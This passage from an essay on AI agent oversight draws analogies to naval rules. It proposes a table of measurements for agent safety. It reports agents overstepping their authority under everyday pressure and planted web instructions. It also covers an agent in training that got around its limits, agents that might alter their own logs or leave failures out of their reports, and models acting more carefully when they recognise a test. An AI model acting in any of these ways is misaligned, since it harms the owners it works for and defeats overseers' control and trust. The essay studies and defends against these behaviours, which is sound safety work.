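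Whether an action is reversible can also depend on where the agent performs it. The model that submitted a real government form did roughly what it would have done on the practice site, but the submission had real effects. A permission to "fill out and submit forms" should therefore name the site, and software outside the model should check the address.

Agents do sometimes face opponents, such as people who plant hidden instructions on a web page, and those opponents can learn an agent's rules, as opponents have learned a navy's. But ordinary circumstances may be the larger problem. In matched versions of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under everyday pressures and 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious instructions. Training against attacks may have helped less with everyday pressures, though the study didn't test that explanation.

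### What software does better

A captain on patrol relies on his memory of the rules, while software can check them before every action and doesn't get tired. But checking costs money. OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That expense may be justified for an agent that moves money but not for one that sorts photographs.

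Investigators can also learn more about an agent's actions than the Navy's inquiry could learn about who had said what aboard the Vincennes. An unnamed source in Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) says banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. According to the article, banks are also moving activity records out of the agents' reach, which matters if an agent might alter them. Cuneo and colleagues want the record to separate what an agent attempted from what took effect, and to keep both apart from the agent's own account. Such a log would also show near misses, which navies rarely count.

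A company can give every copy of an agent a new rule at the same moment, without passing it through nine levels of command. A bad rule would reach them all just as fast, so it makes sense to try each change on a few copies first.

People can still be the slow part of the system. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitors raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got around its limits, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If the person who sees the alert has to find someone with the authority to stop an expensive training run, most of the delay will remain. Companies should probably let whoever is on duty stop an agent without asking, but require approval to restart it.

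Finally, a company can put the same agent through the same test a thousand times, resetting its memory after each run, whereas a platoon remembers the last exercise. But models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests, and OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. An agent that is more careful when it recognizes a test would pass without being safe, so the company also needs records from real work.

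### Measurements for a given agent

An agent that can safely issue refunds may not be safe with customer records, so a company should test each class of action separately. It should test with the model, tools and instructions it plans to deploy, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

| Measurement | How to take it | Result that should block or narrow the class |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping | Give the agent real tasks in a copy of the company's systems, with the forbidden action possible but recorded | It exceeds its authority more often than the company decided beforehand to accept |
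| Needless questions | Count requests for permission that the rules had already given | So many that people approve them without reading |
| Response to what matters | Change one feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent | It acts just as readily |
| Stability | Reword the instruction without changing its meaning | It changes its decision |
| Shared mistakes | Give many copies the same unfamiliar case | Most of them make the same harmful error |
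| Combined actions | Let many copies work at once under their normal limits | The total exceeds what anyone would have approved |
| Honest reporting | Compare the agent's account with the separate log | It leaves out failures or unauthorized actions |
| Stopping | Order a halt at random points, without warning | It continues, or leaves the work in a dangerous state |

The first measurement takes many runs. If an agent completes 3,000 varied tasks without overstepping, its true violation rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At 285 unreviewed actions a day, as in the earlier coding example, that would allow a violation every three or four days. The programmer could accept this if the agent only edits files that he can restore. For permanent deletion he would want much better evidence, and the agent should ask first until he has it.

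Averages also hide unreliability. An agent that stays within its limits in 99 percent of runs has only a 37 percent chance of doing so in all of 100 independent runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times in every setup and counted how often an agent stayed within its authority all three times. A company could do the same with more repetitions for its most dangerous classes.

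After deployment, the company should keep measuring the violation rate by randomly sampling actions that nobody reviewed. A reviewer would check each one against the log and decide whether the owner had authorized it before reading the agent's explanation. If violations were more common than in testing, the company should withdraw the class until it knows why.
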